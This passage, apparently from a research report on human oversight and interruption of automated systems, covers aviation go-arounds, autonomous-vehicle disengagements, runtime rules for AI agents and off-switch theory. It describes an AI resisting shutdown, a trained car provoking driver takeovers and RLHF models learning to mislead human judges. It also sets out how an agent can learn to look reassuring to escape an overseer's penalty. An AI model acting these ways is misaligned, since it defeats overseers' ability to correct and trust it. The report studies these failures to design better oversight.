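For the same project, the Presage Group, a consultancy, asked 2,340 pilots to describe a recent unstable approach they had either continued or abandoned. If a pilot had done both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about, so the two groups should contain similar pilots.

The approaches had a lot in common whether pilots went around or landed. The aircraft was too fast in 58% of those that ended in a go-around and 63% of those that ended in a landing, and it was descending too quickly in 47% of each group. Pilots who went around had more often strayed from the flight path (70% against 49%) or met wind shear or poor visibility. They also gave higher average ratings on a six-point scale for their gut feeling of threat (4.30 against 3.29) and for how risky or unmanageable the situation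 seemed (4.20 against 2.36).

Pilots seem to have gone around when they had broken a limit and also felt uneasy, although the rule required a go-around for the broken limit alone. Their recollections may exaggerate this pattern, because they probably remember an approach as calmer if it ended in a safe landing. Asking about a randomly chosen event doesn't remove that bias.

When asked what had influenced their decision to land, pilots gave the most weight to their own experience (2.68 out of 4), then to the crew's competence and coordination. They rated pressure from colleagues at 1.81 and pressure from the company at 1.25. Pilots also tended to regard the limits as unrealistic, and only 45% of those who described landing said that their company reprimanded pilots for breaking them. These pilots mostly described the landing as normal, but tended to agree afterwards that they should not have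 decided to land.

Airline managers weren't monitoring compliance closely either. Of 128 surveyed, only 34 estimated how often crews across the industry comply with go-around policies, and their average guess was 20%. Some airlines' monitoring software also flagged an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although most policies require a go-around for breaking one.

### Would better limits help?

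Blajev and Curtis recommend rewriting the limits so that pilots find them relevant. The surveyed pilots thought they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. Blajev and Curtis also propose separating the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around, because a crew can abandon a landing until they deploy reverse thrust on the runway. Just over half of landing excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing itself, so crews who checked the limits once, at 500 feet, would have missed all of them.

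Another proposal is to allow exceptions that the crew agree in advance. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, provided that it is longer than they need by a set margin, but they would keep to seven on a short, slippery one. The crew still use their judgement, but they do so while they have time to think.

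The Foundation planned a trial before adopting any new limits. Compliance would be a poor measure of whether the new limits worked, because looser limits could raise compliance even if no pilot behaved differently. The mildest unstable approaches would no longer count as unstable, leaving mostly the ones that pilots were already more likely to abandon.

The go-around record mostly supports the idea that a rule gives little protection if operators feel comfortable breaking it. But the rule may also prevent some unstable approaches, since about 96% of approaches are stable, perhaps partly because pilots aim to stay within its limits. A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their crews comply nearly every time. If that is true, the same kind of rule can work when a company takes it seriously. The report also recommends automatic alerts, compliance targets and non-punitive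 follow-up of every unstable landing, and these may matter as much as the limits.

### Counting judgement calls in California

Test drivers in California had much more discretion, because they could take over whenever they thought safety required it. The share of disengagements started by the driver rather than the car has varied widely. In the first reports, covering late 2014 to late 2015, Google's drivers started 69 of the company's 341 disengagements for safety reasons, or about 20%. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, attribute more than three-quarters of Google's driver-initiated cases to software limitations, such as passing too close to a parked car, and the rest to precautions, emergencies and hardware problems.

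In 2022 and 2023, drivers started 86% of disengagements on average, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Some were purely precautionary, but it's hard to say how many because only 4% of reports contained a distinct description of what had happened. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, from the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, reports that between 2014 and 2019, disengagements started by the car fell and those started by drivers rose slightly. DEKRA suggests that drivers either lost confidence in the cars or came to understand the cars' limits better. Those explanations have opposite implications for whether the extra takeovers were justified.

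Crash records don't show whether takeovers were necessary. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that Boggs and colleagues examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or nearly 1,300 disengagements for every crash. Nearly all the takeovers may have been needless, or they may be the reason there were so few crashes.

The companies' disengagement figures can't be compared. In the first reports, Google had one disengagement for every 1,244 miles and Mercedes-Benz had one for every 1.7 miles. Tesla had none, because it hadn't tested on public roads. Google's software may well have been better, but the companies drove in different places and had to decide for themselves which takeovers were needed for safety. Some reported drivers who took over to avoid roadworks or to give a cyclist more room. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles'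 disengagements*, pointed out several shortcomings in the reporting rule. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. A company could also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Under the 2026 rules that ended these reports, companies testing cars must now report hard braking. A case counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The DMV used to learn of such cases from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department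 of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Anyone with the car's log can check whether it braked that hard. But the measure also counts cars that correctly brake for a child, and it misses cars that should have braked and didn't. The new rules require companies to name the object the car braked for, which helps only with the first problem. Still, the state needed measures that don't depend on a driver's unease, because nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the last reporting year had no test driver on board.

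Takeovers, like go-arounds, can be dangerous. In California's early tests, drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after a disengagement (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016, *Autonomous Vehicles*). But drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favaro, Eurich and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulator where the car abruptly handed over control. The car drifted out of its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant thought they had succeeded. Participants hadn't chosen when to take over, so drivers who do may perform better. Even so, an overseer who assumes that a needless takeover wastes only a little time will set the threshold for intervening too low.

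### Rules that enforce themselves

Pilots can ignore a limit, but software can enforce one before an agent acts. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples covers an agent that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here the agent being about to make a transfer. The check is the condition that the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"). If that is true, the enforcement makes the agent wait for the user to approve or reject the transfer. A user who asks the agent to send $100 to their son, Bob, would not be interrupted. If the agent mistakenly picked a new colleague called Bob, the user could stop the transfer.

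That rule imposes a hold. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action such as slowing a car, or make the agent's language model reconsider its plan.

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a collection of 750 risky coding tasks. The agent tried to run code in 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the task had asked for. Excluding those cases, the rules flagged 91%, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% harmless. The collection contained only risky tasks, so the test doesn't measure how often these rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

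One test gave a simulated household robot both dangerous and safe tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that risked dropping or breaking something. With rules, it carried out no dangerous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, rules kept a simulated car within the law every time. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

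These are good results, but the people who wrote the rules knew what kinds of danger the tests contained. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they did worse, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing five of the eight driving violations. Some failures came from rules that were too narrow. For example, a rule against deleting critical system files might cover only the files named in the examples, not similar ones. Other rules were too broad. One banned the robot from pouring any liquid, so it couldn't water a houseplant.

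Rule writers can cover some unforeseen cases by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The transfer rule does this by flagging every recipient outside the family, including people its writer never thought of. The hand-written pouring rule stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that can safely get wet. But these rules raise a false alarm whenever something harmless is missing from the list.

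A written rule can still miss hazards that its trigger doesn't cover. A rule about pouring, for example, never runs if the robot knocks over a full mug. Wang and colleagues accept that new kinds of risk need new rules, and until somebody writes one, an overseer's discomfort may be the only warning. Automatic enforcement doesn't fully solve the pilots' problem either, because people who find a rule annoying can often turn it off, as many Claude Code users do with permission checks.

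### Combining a rule with discomfort

An overseer with a written stop rule can stop the system when either the rule fires or they feel uneasy, or only when both happen. Suppose the rule fires on 60% of harmful actions and 1% of correct ones, while the overseer feels uneasy about 50% of harmful actions and 3% of correct ones. Suppose also that the two signals are independent within each group, so that among harmful actions, and among correct ones, the overseer is equally likely to feel uneasy whether or not the rule fires.

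If the overseer acts on either sign, a harmful action gets through only when neither sign appears. That happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so the overseer catches 80% of harmful actions. Neither sign appears for 0.99 × 0.97 = 96% of correct actions, so about 4% of correct actions cause a false alarm.

An overseer who requires both signs catches 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of harmful actions and stops 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03% of correct ones.

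Which is better depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, C is the cost of a needless stop and L is the loss from a miss, the total costs over 100,000 actions are:

| Stop when | L = 200C | L = 100C | L = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign appears | 7,966C | 5,966C | 4,166C |
| The rule fires, whatever the overseer feels | 8,999C | 4,999C | 1,399C |
| Both signs appear | 14,030C | 7,030C | 730C |

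With these numbers, the chance of harm is about 50% when the rule and discomfort both point to a stop, about 3% when only the rule does, and 0.7% when only discomfort does. Stopping on either sign is therefore best if a miss is more than about 148 times as bad as a needless stop, and requiring both is best if it is less than about 32 times as bad. In between, the overseer should follow the rule and ignore discomfort when the rule doesn't call for a stop. If harm were 10 times as common, the two break-even points would fall to about 15 and 3.

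These thresholds apply to stopping the system outright. If the overseer can instead hold it, at a loss of 0.1C, and find out for certain whether the action is harmful, discomfort without the rule justifies a hold once a miss is about 15 times as bad as a needless stop.

The surveyed pilots behaved much as if they required both a breached limit and their own discomfort before going around, although their airlines had told them to act on the limit alone. Requiring both can be sensible if going around is nearly as dangerous as landing. But it makes the rule useless whenever the operator is at ease for a bad reason, as the Uber driver in Tempe was while looking at her phone, so a rule that guards against inattention has to apply whether or not the operator agrees.

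### When the two signs overlap

A written rule and an overseer's discomfort are rarely independent. An overseer who knows the rule may grow uneasy as the system nears the rule's limit, and the same harmless oddity may trigger the rule and unsettle the overseer. The next table gives the share of harmful actions caught, followed by the share of correct actions stopped. Complete overlap means the rule's trigger and the overseer's discomfort coincide as often as their individual rates allow, and partial overlap is about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

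| Stop when | Independent | Partial overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign appears | 80%, 4% | 70%, 3.5% | 60%, 3% |
| Both signs appear | 30%, 0.03% | 40%, 0.5% | 50%, 1% |

When both signs appear, the chance of harm is about 50% if they are independent but only about 7% if they partly overlap. If they overlap completely, discomfort never detects harm that the rule misses, so acting on discomfort alone produces only false alarms.

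If operators mostly feel discomfort about dangers that the rule's writers didn't foresee, intervening whenever the rule is triggered or the operator is uncomfortable catches more than 80% of harmful actions. Something like this may happen in hospitals, where families often raised the alarm about patients whose warning scores looked normal.

A company could measure the overlap by replaying recorded runs with the rule's alerts hidden, asking overseers to mark the actions that make them uneasy, and then checking which actions were really harmful.

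## What does a machine learn from being interrupted?

Developers can also use interruptions as training data. When they do, whoever decides when to interrupt a system helps decide how it will behave later. If a test driver takes over whenever the car brakes hard, a car trained on those takeovers may learn to brake gently even when a child is in the road. If the driver never takes over because they are looking at a phone, some training methods will treat everything the car did as acceptable.

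### Learning from takeovers

The simplest way to train a robot on human examples is to have it copy an expert. This works badly once the robot makes a small mistake, because it gets into situations the expert never met, where it has no example to copy. An older remedy called DAgger let a partly trained robot share control with the expert, and a weighted coin toss decided at each moment whose action to carry out. That exposed the robot to its own mistakes, but the controls could feel sluggish to the expert, which probably made the examples worse.

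In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the driver decide when to intervene. The driver takes the wheel when the car seems to be getting into danger, steers it back to safety and presses a button to return control. The car trains only on what the driver did while in control.

The takeovers also provide an estimate of risk. Several neural networks each output an action, and the car's "doubt" is how much those actions differ. The system records the doubt at every takeover and averages the last quarter of the records, when the car was closest to fully trained. That average becomes the threshold above which a situation counts as unsafe.

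Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the trained car's collision rate was 12 times lower when it started in situations below the threshold than in those above it. A real test car, driving among simulated obstacles, had no collisions and never left the road, but it drove too little for that to prove much.

One weakness of the threshold is that it depends only on moments when the driver took over. The calculation leaves out how much doubt there was while the driver was content, so it doesn't account for how often the threshold would cause a false alarm.

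Doubt also measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a case where a car ahead turned suddenly and the human supervisor wanted to step in, but a fixed threshold on this kind of doubt triggered no alarm. In another case, the threshold triggered a request for help on a curve that the car was already handling well. The paper's method learns to predict when the supervisor would step in, and requests help at those moments.

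### What silence means

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the periods when the driver leaves the car alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that this wastes information, because a person who could have stepped in and didn't was presumably satisfied. To use that information, they model how people decide:

chance of intervening = Φ(value of the person's own action − value of the action they expect from the robot − effort of stepping in).

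This is a probit model, in which the function Φ turns the result into a probability. It gives 50% for a result of 0, about 84% for 1 and about 98% for 2.

In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose, for illustration, that taking over would improve the expected outcome by 3 units and takes 1 unit of effort. The person then intervenes with a probability of about 98%. If the jar is plastic and the improvement is only 0.5, the probability falls to about 31%. If the jar is glass but awkward controls raise the effort to 3, the probability is 50%. The person has to act on a prediction, so someone who wrongly expects the robot to swerve won't intervene, however valuable the jar is.

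When a person doesn't intervene, MILE infers that they didn't expect to improve on the robot's action by much more than the effort of stepping in. When stepping in is hard, this is only weak evidence that the action was good. For the nurses who feared embarrassment, the effort of calling for help was high, so their silence was poor evidence that a patient was well. The model also has no term for whether the person is watching, so it would treat an inattentive person's silence as approval.

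On a real robot that had to fit a block through an eight-sided hole, MILE reached 80% success after 12 attempts in which a person could intervene. In a study with 10 people, it predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. MILE also outperformed most of the other methods tested in simulation, but that result is less convincing because the simulated people followed MILE's own model of when to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model accounts only for the current moment, whereas real people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

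### How good are the corrections?

Both methods assume that the person knows better than the robot. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-OIL* by having eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. They then scored each action with a value function, which estimates how close an action brings the robot to finishing the task.

People stepped in mainly when progress had stalled. The robot's actions at those moments were about as good as at other times, so people were reacting to a run of poor results rather than a single bad move. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right, compared with 8.4% for random guesses.

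The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. The participants knew how to operate robots remotely, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The value function may have undervalued some of these corrections, since it was learned and a person may grasp an object from a different but equally good side. The result also doesn't show that people were wrong to intervene. Someone can correctly see that a robot is stuck but choose a bad way to free it, and a robot that copies every correction will copy that one too.

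Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, and it gets a small bonus for actions a person took during a takeover. The bonus can backfire because reinforcement learning also credits the steps that led up to a reward. Suppose the bonus is 1 and credit shrinks by 10% with each step back. The mistake that caused the takeover then gets 0.9 credit and the step before it gets 0.81, so the robot learns to repeat mistakes that lead to takeovers.

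To prevent this, they keep two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other includes only the reward for completing the task, and it alone determines how much credit earlier steps receive. In simulation, the robot's performance fell as the bonus grew if it had only one estimate, but stayed stable with two. A real two-armed robot trained with the bonus put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while one trained without the bonus never did.

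Other recent work is similarly cautious. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, treats human corrections as mixed in quality. A method called RLIF doesn't require good corrections. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF uses only the start of a takeover, which it counts as a penalty.

| Method | What it learns from a takeover | What it learns from silence |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Copy what the person did | Nothing |
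| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | The person expected to do clearly better | The robot's action was good enough |
| RLIF | Avoid what led to the takeover | No penalty |
| Q-OIL (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | Try what the person did | Nothing beyond whether the task succeeds |

### Provoking takeovers

A robot can also learn to depend on being rescued. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car without any reward for reaching its destination. The car learned mainly from one experienced driver, who could take over at any time. After each takeover, training raised the estimated value of the driver's action and lowered the estimated value of the car's. Training also penalized the car for making the driver take over. The trained car completed 85% of test drives on roads it hadn't seen before.

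When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, the car learned to head straight for the edge of the road. The driver then had to take over, and training gave the car some of the credit for the driver's good steering. In the tests, with nobody to take over, the car completed only 2% of its drives. The car could learn this behaviour, which Huang and colleagues describe as tricking the driver, without any notion of a driver, because driving at the edge had led to high values. Mistakes lead to high values in much the same way when a bonus for takeovers is passed back to the actions that came before.

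A flat penalty for every takeover also failed. The car learned to stay still, because a stationary car gives nobody a reason to intervene, and it again completed 2% of its drives. Huang and colleagues suspect that badly timed takeovers caused this. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) had already described the problem. By the time a person reacts, the car may be steering itself out of danger, and the penalty then falls on the correct action.

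The solution in both papers is to make the penalty depend on how much the two disagree:

penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the driver's).

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The penalty is 0 if the car's and driver's arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It applies only at the first moment of the takeover.

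The evidence is thin, because Huang and colleagues ran each of these variations once, with one driver. Newer documented cases of provoked takeovers are hard to find. But the mechanism isn't specific to cars, and it could affect any agent whose training credits it with work a person did to rescue it.

### Learning to look reassuring

An agent that loses reward whenever it makes its overseer uneasy may learn to look ordinary instead of acting well. In the worked example, only 60 of the 3,057 actions that caused discomfort were harmful. If each case carries the same penalty, 98% of the total penalty falls on correct actions that looked odd. The agent can reduce its penalty most by giving up unusual methods, including good ones like AlphaGo's move 37.

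If the agent instead stopped doing harm entirely, its correct actions would still cause discomfort 3% of the time, leaving 3,000 cases, a reduction of only about 2%. The agent would get exactly the same reduction, and so the same penalty, if it did as much harm as before but its harmful actions came to look as ordinary as its correct ones.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* left most of the hidden defects in place. If their approval had been the reward, training would have encouraged that faulty code while discouraging code that failed visibly.

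Language models provide direct evidence of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used human approval to train models to answer questions about long passages and write programs, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. These figures may not carry over to interruptions, because people were judging finished answers rather than an agent at work. But an overseer who interrupts based on appearances probably creates the same kind of pressure to look right.

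Developers can reduce the pressure by penalising an agent only for confirmed harm and using operator discomfort to decide what to check. In the worked example, this would remove the penalty from 2,997 correct actions. Some pressure would remain because the agent still gains from any harm that the checks miss, which is another reason to audit some actions that worried nobody.

### Should a machine ever ignore a stop?

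If people often interrupt for bad reasons, a capable machine might seem justified in ignoring some of their interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a simple model of when it would be. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

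Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is worth +10. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | +10 | 0 | +6 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | +4 |
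| Wait for a person who is wrong 50% of the time | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for a person who is always right is never worse than acting, because the person blocks only bad actions. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting is better in this example as long as they are wrong less than 40% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot were 95% sure the action was good, it would wait only for a person who was wrong less than 5% of the time. If it were certain, it would have no reason to wait for anyone who ever made mistakes.

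Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue that designers should make machines appropriately uncertain about what people want, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result, that a machine dealing with a fallible person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Some people are poor judges of when to stop a machine, though. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

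A machine should accept a stop under the same condition that an overseer should make one, except that the base rate is the machine's own estimate of how often its actions are harmful. Suppose people's stops have a likelihood ratio of 20 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. A machine that estimates its rate of harmful actions at 1 in 1,000 should accept the stop, since that requires a ratio of only about 10. A machine that estimates the rate at 1 in 10,000 would require a ratio of about 100 and would ignore the stop. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the second machine's low estimate leads it to ignore stops it should accept.

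### The case against blind obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that always follows orders can't do better than the person giving them, but one that works out what the person wants from those orders can sometimes correct a mistaken one. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, blind obedience is the best policy only when the person never gives a bad order. In one of their examples, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

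The argument has some force, since people often make things worse when they overrule algorithms. But it depends on the robot having a good model of what people want. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant things. They conclude that robots should lean towards obedience for now. They also suggest a way for a robot to detect a faulty model. One kind of robot they study should follow nearly any first order, so if it is about to disobey one, its model is probably missing something.

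Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a machine can have an error that no order will correct. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. Only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54.

The faulty robot is also uncertain, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it goes ahead whatever the person orders, even a shutdown. The robot is faulty and the action is harmful in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum gain of 2, the average would be −0.6.

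If the shutdown command is built in so that the robot can't overrule it, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. The average result is then 0.9. The rest of the program can contain errors as long as the shutdown command works.

A built-in shutdown still fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown works, and Carey shows that the obvious fixes have problems. A large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working robot shut down for no reason. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing removes its reason to resist, but only until it finds some small advantage in getting around the switch.

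*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug, though both sides want today's machines to obey when in doubt. Carey's point matters more in practice, because a machine with a serious error can be just as confident as one without, so its confidence is a poor reason to let it continue.

Designers can handle the cases of the child and the toddler without making the machine judge each stop for itself. They can decide beforehand who is allowed to stop it, and how it should stop when an abrupt halt would be dangerous. If the machine has evidence that an authorised stop is a mistake, it can stop first and then present the evidence. Little is lost by stopping first when the overseer has only paused it.

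## What should an overseer do when an agent's action looks odd?

An overseer who has paused an agent still has to know what to ask next. Suppose somebody tells an agent to free disk space on a company server. It clears some old logs, then starts deleting a 400-gigabyte directory called atlas_v2, which the overseer doesn't recognise. No written rule covers the deletion, and the directory could be left over from an abandoned project or be the only copy of a customer's data.

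The overseer can work through five steps:

| Step | In this case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the next action can be undone | Permanent deletion can't, unless there is a backup | Inferred |
| Hold the agent at a safe point | Suspend the delete command between files | Scheduled checks tested, choice of safe point inferred |
| Name what is odd | "This may be the only copy" | Partly tested |
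| Find evidence that doesn't come from the agent | Look at the files, the backup and the owner's answer | Partly tested |
| Resume, correct or halt | Depends on what the check finds | Mostly inferred |

Researchers have studied some of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

### Can the next action be undone?

The overseer should focus on the agent's next action, because pausing the agent can't restore files it has already deleted. An overseer who isn't sure whether a backup exists should assume that it doesn't. They also need to decide quickly, because an agent that deletes 1,000 files a second will delete 30,000 in half a minute.

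Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody needs the directory, and that losing it would be 100 times as bad as a needless halt. If a needless halt causes a loss of C, the expected loss is 10C from letting the agent continue, 0.9C from halting it, and perhaps 0.1C from a hold. These numbers are invented, but the loss from a hold is so much smaller that the overseer could be badly wrong about them and still be right to pause the agent.

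### Pausing at a safe point

Deletion is easy to pause, because the overseer can stop it between any two files and a half-deleted directory is rarely worse than a fully deleted one. But the overseer must make sure that the deletion itself stops, because a command may keep running after the agent that launched it has paused.

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an intervention, unlike an emergency stop, should leave the system able to resume. In one example, a driver sees a group of preschoolers approaching a car that is parking itself. The driver stops the car until they have passed, and then it finishes parking. Herrmann also wants the system to return to normal automatically when the intervention ends, so that nobody can forget to switch it back. These are design proposals that Herrmann doesn't test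 in the chapter.

Agreeing on pause points beforehand would be better still, because the overseer wouldn't have to catch the deletion in progress. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said that being able to take control at any time left them unsure when to check. Their later experiment, in which scheduled checks saved time and most people preferred them, is the best evidence for agreed pause points. It didn't involve irreversible errors, so the advice to put a check just before the first permanent deletion is an inference. Here, the agent could have listed every directory it meant to delete, with sizes, before deleting any of them.

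Some developers already do much of their supervision before the agent acts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, and they also watched it and reviewed its work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews don't establish how well these practices work.

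### Naming what is odd

An overseer who says "I don't recognise this directory" is describing their own knowledge. To investigate the action, they need a claim about the directory or the agent that a check could prove wrong, such as that somebody still uses these files, that no other copy exists, or that the request never covered this part of the disk. Each of these claims needs a different check.

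*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) provides some support for being explicit. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users find errors in the work of a web-browsing agent. In the second, people found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps.

The third study tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Naming what looks odd will therefore probably make the check quicker, but it may also make overseers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

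An overseer who still can't name anything after a few minutes should keep the hold in place and ask somebody who knows the server.

### Evidence the agent didn't write

The overseer can next ask the agent why it is deleting atlas_v2. The agent might answer that the directory is an unused cache, which is useful if it suggests something to check. The explanation alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an agent that is wrong about the directory being unused will say much the same as one that is right.

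People often accept such accounts. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

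Passing tests can mislead people in the same way. If the agent wrote the tests, they are part of its own account.

For atlas_v2, the overseer can look at when the files last changed, see whether a running program has any of them open, try restoring one from the backup, and ask whoever created the directory. Suppose 80% of directories that somebody needs have changed in the past month, compared with 5% of those nobody needs. Finding recent changes would then raise the chance that somebody needs this one from 10% to 64%, and finding none would lower it to about 2.3%. That is still above the 1% threshold for a loss of 100C, so the overseer should keep looking.

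A successful test of the backup instead reduces the loss from a mistake. If the loss from a wrong deletion is now only 5C, mainly in time spent restoring files, the threshold rises to about 17% and the agent can go ahead.

### Resume, correct or halt

If the checks show that nobody needs the directory, the overseer should let the agent resume and note what atlas_v2 was, so the next person doesn't stop over it too.

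If somebody does need atlas_v2, a correction may be enough. The overseer can restore the files, tell the agent to leave that directory alone and ask for a list before it deletes anything else. They should also check its earlier deletions, because whatever misled it this time may have misled it before. A halt makes more sense if the agent ignored an instruction or got around a restriction, since it may not follow a new instruction either.

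If nobody can settle the question that day, the agent can leave the directory in place and free space elsewhere. This is also the best option if the disk is nearly full and a long wait would crash the server.

Taking over is riskier than it looks, and the best evidence comes from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about cars that ask their driver to take control. One analysis it cites found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review counts a takeover as complete when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, but the driver may not yet understand the traffic. Takeover times also have a long tail, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

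Drivers who get very little warning before taking over from an automated car respond quickly but drive badly, partly because they overreact. More warning helps up to a point, but they do worse again when it comes far too early, perhaps partly because they mistake the request for a false alarm.

An overseer who has been watching closely may do better than these drivers, but one who hasn't followed the job and starts deleting files by hand halfway through is in a similar position to a driver who has just looked up. Putting the agent on hold gives the overseer time to catch up, which a driver in moving traffic usually doesn't have.

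### The same case with a reversible action

Now suppose the agent moves atlas_v2 to a recycling folder instead of deleting it. If having to move it back would be half as bad as a needless halt, the expected loss from letting the agent continue is 10% of 0.5C, or 0.05C. That is less than the 0.1C loss from a hold, so the overseer should investigate the directory while the agent continues.

However, moving files to another folder on the same disk doesn't free any space. The agent will eventually have to empty the folder, and that is the irreversible step, so the overseer should schedule the check just before it.

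The move can also have effects that moving the directory back won't undo. If a billing program reads from atlas_v2, it might send customers the wrong invoices while the files are missing. So even though the files are safe, the overseer should check straight away whether anything is using the directory.

### A half-finished database migration

Pausing is much harder to get right when the agent is changing a live database. Suppose it is moving customer records in batches from an old table to a new one, and the overseer notices that the new table lacks a column they expected. If the agent stops partway through a batch, the website may be unable to find some customers. The paused job may also keep the table locked, so nobody else can use it.

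Suppose an immediate pause would cause an outage that does 5C of harm, while the current batch will finish in two minutes and leave the database usable. The overseer again thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is doing something wrong. Waiting for the batch to finish avoids 4.5C of expected harm, because there is a 90% chance that the outage would be unnecessary. Waiting is better unless two more minutes of a faulty migration would do more than 45C of extra harm.

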